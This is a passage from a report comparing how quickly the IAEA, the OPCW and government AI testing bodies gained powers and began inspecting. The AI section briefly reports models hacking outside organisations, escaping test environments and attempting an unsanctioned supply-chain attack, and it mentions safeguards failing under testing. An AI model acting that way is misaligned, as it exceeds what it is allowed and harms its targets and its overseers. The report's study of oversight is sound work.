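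The reply is persuasive as a defence of the inspectors, but it is a weaker defence of the system as a whole. A government that wanted a bomb had good reason to build it in secret plants and leave its declared material alone, and Fischer himself thought this the likelier route. Accurate accounts of a country's declared uranium gave other governments little assurance if its weapons programme used none of it. Yet experts and critics spent much of the late 1970s and 1980s arguing about whether inspectors could detect small losses from large declared plants, a preoccupation that Fischer called "mufomania", after the initials of "material unaccounted for".

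### New methods, then new powers

The IAEA improved quickly once governments wanted it to. North Korea's safeguards agreement, based on the same model as Iraq's, took effect in April 1992. The next month North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors took samples, and sensitive laboratory analysis showed several operations. American satellite images also revealed two undeclared buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 1 April, less than a year after the agreement took effect, the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

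None of this required a new treaty. The IAEA had gained better analytical methods, access to intelligence and a Board prepared to act. But detecting a false declaration did not get inspectors into the two buildings, and at the end of 1995 they still could not confirm how much plutonium North Korea had made.

Wider rights of routine access took much longer. In December 1993 the Board endorsed a programme to strengthen safeguards, and in 1995 it approved the measures that needed no new legal authority. The rest went into the Additional Protocol, a supplement to each state's existing agreement. A committee drafted it over 55 meetings, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997, almost six years after its first finding against Iraq.

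The protocol addressed the weaknesses that Iraq had exposed. States would have to give the IAEA more information about their nuclear activities. Inspectors would be able to enter any building on a nuclear site, which would have included the other structures at Tuwaitha, and to visit factories that made parts for enrichment plants, even if those factories held no nuclear material. Some European governments objected that this threatened trade secrets and might conflict with their constitutions, much as they had objected to broad access in 1970.

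The protocol also led to delays like those of the 1970s, because each state had to accept it separately. Fischer warned in the IAEA Bulletin that this could be slow, noting that the Euratom agreement had taken six years to negotiate and bring into force. He was still fairly optimistic, because governments seemed less suspicious of the protocol than they had been of the original model agreement.

Each safeguards agreement under the NPT took effect separately, so the IAEA had no single start date for this work. The table uses the first agreement and those of the largest industrial members. Times in the table run from the treaty's entry into force, although the IAEA had been inspecting under other agreements since 1962.

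| Milestone | Date for IAEA safeguards under the NPT | Time from founding date |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 5 March 1970 | – |
| Opening date | Finland: 9 February 1972 | 23 months |
| | Euratom states: 21 February 1977 | Almost 7 years |
| | Japan: 2 December 1977 | 7 years and 9 months |
| First action | First inspection under an NPT agreement, February 1972 at the earliest | At least 23 months |
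| Full coverage | Main industrial members: March 1979 at the earliest | At least 9 years |
| | All members: agreements still missing at the end of 1996 | More than 26 years |
| Tested effectiveness | Iraq, July 1991: missed a secret programme, though declared material was intact | 21 years and 4 months |
| | North Korea, April 1993: detected a false declaration | 23 years |

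## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons after 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains its own inspection rules, which every country accepted by joining, so the OPCW, unlike the IAEA, could start inspections without a separate agreement with each government. Governments had also spent four years preparing before the treaty took effect. Within ten months of that date, the OPCW had inspected every weapons site its original members had declared. Inspections of civilian chemical plants spread much more slowly, mainly because governments were late with their laws, declarations and payments.

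### From signature to entry into force

Governments began negotiating the treaty in 1968 and agreed on a text in September 1992, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's fact sheet *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but no earlier than January 1995. The 65th country ratified it on 31 October 1996, so it took effect on 29 April 1997, more than two years after the earliest possible date.

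The signatories set up a preparatory commission on the day the treaty opened for signature, and it first met in The Hague four weeks later. The commission had 162 member governments by the end and took every decision by consensus. One working group dealt with money, staff and buildings, and another with verification. Expert groups under them worked out the details, while a provisional secretariat did the daily work.

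The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Final Report* (1997) describes what was in place two weeks before the treaty took effect:

- guidelines for inspecting the plants that destroy chemical weapons, and criteria for how often to inspect weapons stores
- draft policies on confidential information, inspectors' health and safety, and visas
- about 15,000 items of equipment, checked against agreed specifications
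- a laboratory and equipment store, open since September 1996
- an agreement with the Dutch government on the headquarters, and a new building under construction.

The commission had a core of 123 posts until the 65th ratification, which released a second budget of 30.4 million Dutch guilders and another 106 posts. By April 1997, the secretariat had filled only 175 of the 229 posts. Over the four years, governments approved budgets of about 146 million guilders, or roughly $75 million at 1997 exchange rates.

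Inspector training also waited for the 65th ratification. In January 1997, 148 trainees started a 20-week course held at 24 locations in 14 countries. The last part, trial inspections in countries such as China, Germany and Japan, was still going on when the treaty took effect. The course ended around the end of May, just before the first real inspections on 1 June.

The commission therefore used its four years of lead time to produce the rules and equipment, but assembled its inspectorate in the last seven months. Waiting saved money, because inspectors hired for the earliest possible date would have had nothing to inspect for two years. But it also left no slack, so if the course had started a few months later, the first inspections would probably have been late too.

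Slow ratification also reduced the number of inspectors available at the start. Of the 135 trainees who passed, the OPCW immediately hired the 111 whose countries had ratified the treaty, and it hired 14 of the other 24 later in the year. The first 111 included 42 industrial chemists and production specialists, 29 experts on chemical munitions and 17 analytical chemists. Since most already had a relevant profession, the course had to teach them how to inspect rather than teach them chemistry.

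### What the commission could not settle

The commission's final report also lists more than 50 unresolved issues. Governments had not agreed on staff regulations, the first budget, who would pay for inspections of weapons sites, or detailed procedures for challenge inspections. They had not even fully agreed on what counted as a chemical weapon. Some issues were much narrower, such as how to treat plants that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin.

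Inspectors most urgently needed an agreed list of the equipment they could bring. Without one, a host government could reject any item. The members took up the problem at their first conference, which opened on 6 May 1997. India wanted all the equipment to be commercially available to every member, and accepted a compromise only on the last day. Under the compromise, governments would have the right to familiarise themselves with each item beforehand, and could refuse an item if they had not had the chance.

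The conference took more than 75 decisions in under three weeks, but *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle, 1997) points out that the commission had prepared most of them over four years and the delegates only had to approve them. The delegates were much less willing to compromise on new questions. They needed a week to fill the 41 seats on the Executive Council, which had to be in place before they could appoint a director-general. A dispute over the director-general's diplomatic rank then delayed the budget. The conference ended with 24 issues unresolved.

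Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* reports that OPCW spokesmen described the organisation as fully operational at the end of May 1997. It was ready to carry out inspections, but some of its other systems were not yet ready for use. Experts from member states had found the security of its document system inadequate, so staff had to copy and file the declarations on paper throughout that year.

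The missing procedures caused less trouble than one might expect. The secretariat put the expert groups' draft lists of inspection activities into a training manual, and inspectors worked from it even though governments never formally adopted many of the lists. The OPCW approved a full inspection manual only after several years of practice, and distributed it in January 2001. A new inspectorate can evidently start work before its rules are finished, at least for routine visits to cooperative hosts.

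### The first year of inspections

The inspectors went first to American plants that were already destroying chemical weapons. They then worked through the other declared weapons sites and the "Schedule 1" sites, which handle chemicals with few uses except as weapons. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) describes the situation at the end of 1997.

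| Type of site | Sites given an initial inspection | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Former weapons production plants | 34 | All inspected on time, starting in August |
| Weapons stores | 26 | Completed on 11 November |
| Schedule 1 sites | 24 | Completed on 2 November |
| Schedule 2 industrial plants | 4 of 108 | Started in mid-November |

By then the OPCW had completed 125 inspections at 107 sites in 22 countries. By mid-February 1998, according to Leklem, it had finished initial inspections at all the weapons-related and Schedule 1 sites declared by the original members. Russia was not an original member because it ratified the treaty later in 1997.

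One reason for this speed was the small number of sites. The preparatory commission had also planned for a heavy initial workload. Its experts recommended inspecting weapons and Schedule 1 sites first and visiting several similar sites on one trip. The OPCW followed that advice and fitted the 125 inspections into 83 trips.

Like the IAEA, the OPCW negotiates a detailed agreement for many of the sites it inspects regularly, but it also began inspecting before these agreements were finished. By the end of 1997 its inspectors had visited all 80 sites, although the Executive Council had approved only two of the agreements and the other 78 were still in preparation. The IAEA had spent years negotiating similar documents for plants in the Euratom countries.

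Monitoring the destruction of weapons took far more of the inspectors' time than the initial inspections did. The OPCW kept permanent teams at three American destruction plants, and monitoring destruction in the United States used 61% of all inspector-days in 1997. Schedule 1 and industrial sites used 8%. The OPCW trained a second group of inspectors between January and May 1998 and had 205 inspectors by the end of the year.

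Inspection teams rated their hosts' cooperation as above average in more than 90% of the 125 inspections in 1997. Yet hosts restricted the use of approved equipment in 37 inspections, which made the work slower and harder. Some governments also demanded copies of the inspectors' notebooks, and the Executive Council supported them. Kelle (1998), in *CWC Update*, thought this contradicted the spirit of the treaty, which depends on independent inspectors. Both disputes were about how much control a host has over an inspection, which four years of preparation had not settled.

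### Late declarations

Each member had to send the OPCW an initial declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, covering any chemical weapons and civilian plants that handled certain chemicals. Most governments missed the deadline. The shares below come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003).

| Date | Members that had submitted an initial declaration |
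|---|---|
| 30 days after entry into force | 35% |
| End of 1997 | 70% |
| End of 1998 | 71% |
| End of 1999 | 73% |
| End of 2000 | 96% |
| End of 2002 | 97% |

The share hardly moved for two years, even though the Executive Council and the annual conferences repeatedly urged governments to comply. Then, in 2000, the director-general wrote to the foreign ministers of 32 countries and assigned one of his directors to help their officials. All 32 submitted declarations that year. The most common obstacles seem to have been missing laws and poor preparation at home, so the OPCW could probably have ended much of the delay earlier by offering the same help. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's lower figure of 85% for early 2006 may reflect countries that joined after 2002.)

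A count of countries with missing or incomplete declarations gives Nepal the same weight as the United States, whose declaration was not complete until 2000. The American delay left chemical companies in other countries with more than their share of inspections. At the November 1998 conference, a group led by Western countries sought to limit repeat inspections. The members eventually agreed that in 1999 the OPCW would carry out at most 38 Schedule 2 inspections in countries that had declared their plants, and reserved 50 for countries that had not. This was meant to keep the American share of inspections from falling on other countries, but it only partly succeeded.

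The American delay also weakened pressure on other countries. Leklem wrote in April 1998 that several countries were reportedly in no hurry to ratify the treaty while the United States was breaking its rules. American officials found it harder to question India's declaration, which lacked information on suspected nerve agent capabilities, or to complain that Iran had not submitted one.

### Late payments

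In mid-April 1997, before the treaty took effect, 97 governments still owed the preparatory commission a total of 11.3 million guilders for its final phase, more than a third of that phase's budget.

The OPCW itself then ran short of cash from May to August. It had to pay about 5 million guilders a month in salaries, rent and other fixed costs, and to set aside 11 million for the commission's remaining obligations. It put off hiring staff and buying equipment until the members' contributions arrived. When they did, it had too few staff in personnel and purchasing to spend the money before the end of the year. It finished 1997 with 36.1 million guilders of its 88.8 million budget unspent.

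Late payments caused only part of that surplus. Some of the budget's assumptions were also wrong, because nobody had run inspections like these before. For four months the OPCW had too little money, though from the year-end accounts alone it would seem to have had more than it needed. The 47 members that paid nothing towards the 1997 budget owed only 4.4% of the total, so most of the shortage must have come from larger contributors that paid late.

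Members' payments did not become reliable as the organisation grew. In November 1998, members owed nearly a quarter of that year's budget. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) lists budget shortfalls from 2000 onwards among the main reasons the number of inspections differed from the number members had approved. It does not separate their effect from that of late declarations and delays in destroying weapons, so it is unclear how many inspections the lack of money prevented. The OPCW also could not afford to replace worn-out equipment or equipment that manufacturers no longer supported. The number of inspectors fell to 173 by the end of 2002, although the OPCW considered this enough for its planned work in 2003.

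### Five years of inspections

By the end of 2002, the OPCW had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 countries. About 62% were at weapons-related sites, counting changes of team at destruction plants as inspections, and these took up 85% of inspectors' working days. Of the other 502, 107 were at Schedule 1 sites and 395 were at industrial plants.

The OPCW began inspecting the chemical industry in stages. It started visiting Schedule 2 plants in November 1997 and had started inspecting Schedule 3 plants by September 1998 (OPCW, 1998). Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that armies have also used in weapons. The treaty did not allow inspections of other plants that make organic chemicals until three years after it took effect.

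| Type of plant | Sites expected in the 1997 budget | Sites declared by end of 1997 | Sites declared by end of 2002 | Inspections by end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 950 | 265 | 438 | 198 |
| Schedule 3 | 1,500 | 394 | 497 | 100 |
| Other chemical plants | 15,000 | 3,589 | 4,117 | 97 |

The planners had greatly overestimated the number of sites. Missing declarations explain only part of the difference, since the totals remained far below the estimates even after the United States declared its industry. Some governments may also have failed to identify all their plants. In mid-2001 the OPCW began searching public sources for plants that members might have overlooked.

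Of the declared Schedule 2 sites, 156 were large enough to qualify for inspection, and several had received more than one visit by the end of 2002. Another 3,990 chemical plants qualified, but inspectors had made only 97 visits to them, or about one for every 41 plants. The rules allowed this because the OPCW chooses these plants partly at random and does not have to visit each one. But it meant that most of the chemical industry had only a small chance of an inspection in any year.

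### How well do the inspections work?

The early inspections caught mistakes in what governments had declared. In 1997, inspectors found undeclared buildings and equipment inside declared weapons sites, as well as toxic agent that a government had drained from its weapons and not declared. By the end of 2002, ten of the 11 countries that had declared former weapons production plants had amended the details after inspections and talks with the OPCW.

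The evidence from industry is weaker. Inspectors recorded 15 uncertainties during Schedule 2 inspections up to the end of 2001, and all were eventually resolved. The plants may have been complying, but inspectors relied heavily on records and visual checks. By the end of 2002, they had used the OPCW's own analytical equipment at an industrial plant only once, in March 2001. At the end of 2002, about 70% of the data on imports of Schedule 2 chemicals also did not match the exporters' data. The OPCW attributed this to causes such as clerical errors, goods in transit and differences in national rules. Those explanations are plausible, but so many innocent mismatches would make a suspicious one hard to spot.

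In routine inspections, inspectors visit only the sites that governments declare, the same weakness that let Iraq hide its nuclear programme from the IAEA. Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap, but by the end of 2002 no member had requested one or asked for an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use.

The OPCW prepared for a challenge inspection anyway. It set aside equipment that it could have ready within 24 hours, and held a practice inspection in Brazil in 1999. But its exercises exposed problems. In one, a sample sat at the host country's border for more than 15 months. Governments had still not agreed on how to protect samples sent abroad for analysis, and a third of members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors. These problems had done little harm to routine inspections, because the OPCW could plan around them, but they could matter a great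 deal in a challenge inspection, where delay gives the host time to remove evidence.

National laws could also obstruct inspections. The American bill that Leklem described in April 1998 would have let the president block a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty does not allow members to refuse one. It would also have barred inspectors from sending samples out of the country. American officials thought these provisions were unlikely to be used, but other members could have cited them to justify similar limits.

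Syria was later a much harder test of the system. Leklem had named it in 1998 as one of several suspected chemical weapons states that had not signed the treaty. It joined in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. OPCW staff found gaps in its declaration and spent years asking the government to explain them. Like the IAEA in North Korea, they could tell that the declaration was unreliable but could not make the government correct it.

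For each date, the table gives the time elapsed since signature on 13 January 1993 and since entry into force. No date before the first inspection of an American plant counts as full coverage of industry.

| Milestone | Date for the OPCW | Time from signature | Time from founding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date | 29 April 1997 | 4 years and 3 months | – |
| Opening date | 29 April 1997 | 4 years and 3 months | Same day |
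| First action | First inspections, 1 June 1997 | 4 years and 4 months | 33 days |
| Full coverage | Original members' weapons sites: mid-February 1998 | 5 years and 1 month | 9 and a half months |
| | Industry: May 2000 at the earliest | More than 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Tested effectiveness | Weapons sites, 1997: inspectors found errors in declarations | Less than 5 years | Within 8 months |
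| | Challenge inspections: no request by the end of 2002 | Almost 10 years | 5 years and 8 months |
| | Syria, after October 2013: detected gaps but could not close them | More than 20 years | More than 16 years |

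## Government AI bodies since 2023

The first government AI bodies began testing advanced models within about a year of their founding, because developers agreed to it. Legal enforcement took much longer. Of the bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, only the EU AI Office can compel developers to act, and it gained most of that power on 2 August 2026, two and a half years after its creation. By late November it had sent companies many questions but had not publicly ordered any changes or fined anyone.

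### Britain's testers

The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. None of these steps required an act of Parliament, so AISI has no strict founding date, and the announcement of the taskforce is the nearest equivalent.

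On 20 May 2024, 13 months after that announcement, AISI published its first technical results, so testing began less than 13 months after the announcement. By the time of publication, AISI had more than 30 technical staff. They had tested how much leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well the models could act as agents, and how well their safeguards held up.

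By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and got some models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. AISI now has £66 million a year, priority access to government supercomputers, and access to leading models before release.

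AISI cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. Companies grant access at their discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former US government AI officials. AISI attributes developers' continued cooperation to the quality of its tests. That may well be part of the reason, but a company can also withdraw if the results become inconvenient.

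In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). A month later, a parliamentary committee's list of ten gaps in British law still included the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to stop a dangerous one (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). New powers may make companies less open with testers who can punish them.

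### The American centre

The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with an initial budget of $10 million. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. That November it published its first joint test with the British institute, an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute therefore took about ten months to get its first access agreements and a year to publish a result, roughly the same pace as in Britain.

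The US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It did not need DeepSeek's consent, because anyone could download the models. The need for a developer's consent therefore mainly limits testing of closed models, which include most of the strongest ones.

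In 2026 the centre lost much of its momentum. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes it as tiny. It still receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also had trouble keeping a leader:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | A new director starts and loses the job within days |
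| July | His successor, Chris Fall, resigns after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute takes over as acting director |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the centre has stopped publishing its test results |
| October | The White House reportedly plans to take three of the centre's senior officials |
| November | The centre still has no permanent director |

By autumn the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had also become unclear who the centre answered to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that, about six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics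 fear politics will influence the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

The CFPB also spent months without a director, but it had guaranteed funding and duties set by law, and it kept hiring. CAISI has no comparable protection, although Congress is considering bills that would establish a new office by statute. An administration can let a voluntary testing body decline without repealing any law.

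### Two years' notice in the EU

In January 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided to create the AI Office within its own digital department. Accounts differ on when the office started work. BABL AI's *New European AI Office to Implement AI Act* gives 21 February, when the decision took effect. Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) gives 16 June, the start date for its full internal structure. The AI Act, the law the office enforces, came into force on 1 August 2024.

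The Act deals separately with "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. For the first year, the office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It relied on a voluntary code of practice that showed companies how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta did not.

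Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can take a model off the EU market.

The office had a lot of lead time, but it grew slowly. In May 2024 the Commission said it would employ more than 140 people. That December, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put the staff at about 85, of whom only around 30 worked on the Act. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called the office "massively understaffed". Its staff passed 140 only in 2026.

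| Date | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical staff | – |
| December 2024 | – | About 85 |
| Mid-2025 | – | More than 100 |
| August to September 2025 | About 250, including about 90 technical staff | More than 125 |
| July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | 145 |

AISI's latest figure is undated but is probably from 2026. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 appears to include only technical staff.

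The AI Office's total headcount overstates its enforcement staff, because four of its six units do other work, such as promoting research and innovation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in July the regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the safety unit had 38. Voss had argued that those two units alone needed at least 200.

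The office is recruiting more staff, but fewer have arrived than some reports suggested. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. Soares had reported the day before that the European Commission had only proposed these posts, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office has since advertised for 40 contract staff. The trade news site Forkast expects this to bring the total to about 165, but adding 40 to July's figure of 145 would give 185. Forkast may have started from the Commission's older figure of 125.

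### The first binding steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only 22 days after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

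Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

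Requesting information by letter is the easiest of the new powers to use. A company that ignores the first letter receives a second request before it risks a fine. Evaluating a model over its developer's objections would take far more technical skill, and the office has not publicly done so.

Two hacking disclosures soon put pressure on the office to go further. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection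 with specific incidents.

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, when it reported that the EU was looking into both companies. One reason is presumably that the Act's duties are tied to putting a model on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on sale anywhere.

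In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter that urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The IAEA and OPCW had the same weakness, although their inspectors could visit the declared sites from the start.

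The parts of the Act that national governments enforce are further behind. Each member state had to name a single point of contact for its market regulators by 2 August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The delay will limit enforcement against many companies that build products on general-purpose models, but it does not affect the AI Office's powers over the models themselves.

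### Why evaluators were hard to hire

The best evidence on recruitment comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. These are good wages in most of Europe, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The EU's fixed pay scales left little room to offer more.

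Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and faced political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, thought that there were very few European AI experts in any case, and that many of them had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

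The office still attracted some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired from Oxford, Google and AISI. By mid-2026 the unit had about 40 people, and Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

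Senior posts were harder to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who helps the office evaluate models, closed in December 2024, but that post and the post of safety unit head were still vacant the following autumn. The Commission had appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as adviser by the time enforcement began, about 20 months after applications closed (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

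AISI recruited more successfully than the AI Office, even though it had no law to enforce. It could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Its starting budget of £100 million was also more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, so the two bodies were partly competing for the same staff.

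The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Office. AISI mainly needed researchers, many of whom want to study the newest models before anyone else can. The AI Office also needed lawyers and investigators, and it had well over 100 legal responsibilities to cover. Even so, AISI had roughly twice as many staff by August 2025, so the AI Office's own hiring rules and budget probably caused much of its difficulty.

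No government has shown that it can evaluate every important model thoroughly. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the scarcest resource for any new regulator is people who can test advanced models in a scientifically valid way. They also argue that no institution, public or private, has yet done such testing at scale, and that the science of measuring AI capabilities is unsettled.

### The milestones nobody has reached

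No AI body has reached full coverage. Britain and the United States have no official list of models that must be tested, so nobody can calculate what share they have covered, even from a long record of tests. The EU's rules apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, but there is no public record of an evaluation under its new powers.

The effectiveness of these bodies is also untested. AISI's staff find weaknesses in every leading model, which is good evidence of their skill, but nobody outside AISI has measured what they miss. The hacking incidents of 2026 are poor evidence either way, because they mostly happened in companies' own tests, over which no government body had clear authority. One incident did involve AISI directly, and in October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches targets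 through software they rely on. Governments that test such models therefore also have to contain them.

The table separates voluntary testing from action under legal powers. Times are measured from April 2023 for Britain, November 2023 for the United States and January 2024 for the EU.

| Milestone | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published tests by consent | May 2024 (13 months) | November 2024 (1 year) | – |
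| Opening date, with legal powers | Not reached | Not reached | 2 August 2026 (2 years and 6 months) |
| First action under those powers | Not reached | Not reached | Requests for information sent 24 August 2026 (2 years and 7 months), but no evaluation or order made public |
| Full coverage | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Tested effectiveness | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

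## What made some start-ups fast and others slow

New bodies lost the most time when they had to wait for a government, legislature or company to act first. Funding explains less of the difference in speed than one might expect. Inherited staff and early preparation both helped, but some bodies that had one or the other were still slow.

The table gives the time from each body's founding to each later milestone. The second column shows when a body's legal powers took effect, not when it started work. The British and American AI testers have no legal powers, so for them "first action" means the first tests they published.

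| Body | Legal powers took effect | First action | Full coverage | Tested effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 3 months | 4 months | Reactors: at least 5 years | 5 months (Browns Ferry); 4 years 5 months (Three Mile Island) |
| CFPB | 12 months; 17 for new powers | 22 months | More than 3 years | 2 years |
| TSA | 3 months | 5 months | Passengers: 1 year; bags: more than 2 years | 2 years 3 months |
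| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | 23 months (Finland) to 7 years 9 months (Japan) | At least 23 months | Main industrial members: at least 9 years | 21 years 4 months |
| OPCW | Same day | 1 month | Weapons sites: 9 and a half months; industry: at least 3 years | Within 8 months |
| AISI | No legal powers | 13 months | Not reached | Not reached |
| CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026) | No legal powers | 12 months | Not reached | Not reached |
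| EU AI Office | 2 years 6 months (main powers) | 2 years 7 months | Not reached | Not reached |

An agency that was quick to take its first action was not always quick to reach full coverage. The NRC and the TSA took about the same time to complete a first action, differing by about a month, but the TSA then staffed every passenger checkpoint within a year, while the NRC took at least five years to put a resident inspector at every reactor. The TSA, at its checkpoints, and the OPCW, at weapons sites, reached full coverage fastest. Both knew early on which places they had to cover, and there were only a few hundred airports and fewer than 100 weapons sites. The CFPB had thousands of lenders to watch, and in most markets it first had to write a rule deciding which ones to supervise.

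### Waiting for others to act

In 1970 the IAEA already had 40 inspectors and eight years of practice, but it could not use the inspectors under the NPT until Finland's agreement took effect 23 months later. Japan's agreement took almost eight years to take effect.

The OPCW also depended on governments, but they had accepted its inspection rules by joining the treaty, so it inspected its first sites after a month. When it needed something more from a government, it had to wait, as the IAEA did. American chemical plants stayed closed to it for three years, mostly because the United States lacked the necessary laws and rules. A new agency can therefore start work sooner if governments give the consent it needs before it is founded.

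Needing consent does not always cause a long delay. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American AI testers access within about ten months, though no law required it, presumably because they saw some benefit in it. Some delays had nothing to do with consent. The NRC could have issued a binding fire safety rule on its own authority after the Browns Ferry fire, but took more than five and a half years to do so.

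### Iraq in 1991

Iraq is a good test because the IAEA worked there under two very different sets of rules. Under the ordinary safeguards agreement, its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year and missed a weapons programme in nearby buildings. On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site in the country.

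*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) is an insider's account of what followed. On 15 April the IAEA set up an "Action Team" of six people, with no budget for the work. The team assembled 35 inspectors, including the agency's own safeguards staff, weapons and enrichment specialists on loan from governments, and experts in unexploded bombs. The inspectors flew to Baghdad on 14 May, 41 days after the resolution.

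The first team located most of the nuclear material that had been under safeguards, but Iraq had stripped the suspect buildings and the team found no proof of a weapons programme. Soon after it left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Iraqi guards kept a second team out of the military camp where the equipment had gone. When they let the team in three days later, the equipment was gone. The team then arrived at another camp without notice. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and two others chased it by car and photographed nearly 100 loaded vehicles. On 7 July, under growing pressure from the Security Council, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment.

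That was 95 days after the resolution, whereas routine safeguards had found nothing in ten years. The IAEA still relied heavily on its existing safeguards staff. The big changes were their right to enter undeclared sites, the intelligence they received, and the Security Council's readiness to punish a refusal. The borrowed specialists also helped, but they could have achieved little without access to the sites.

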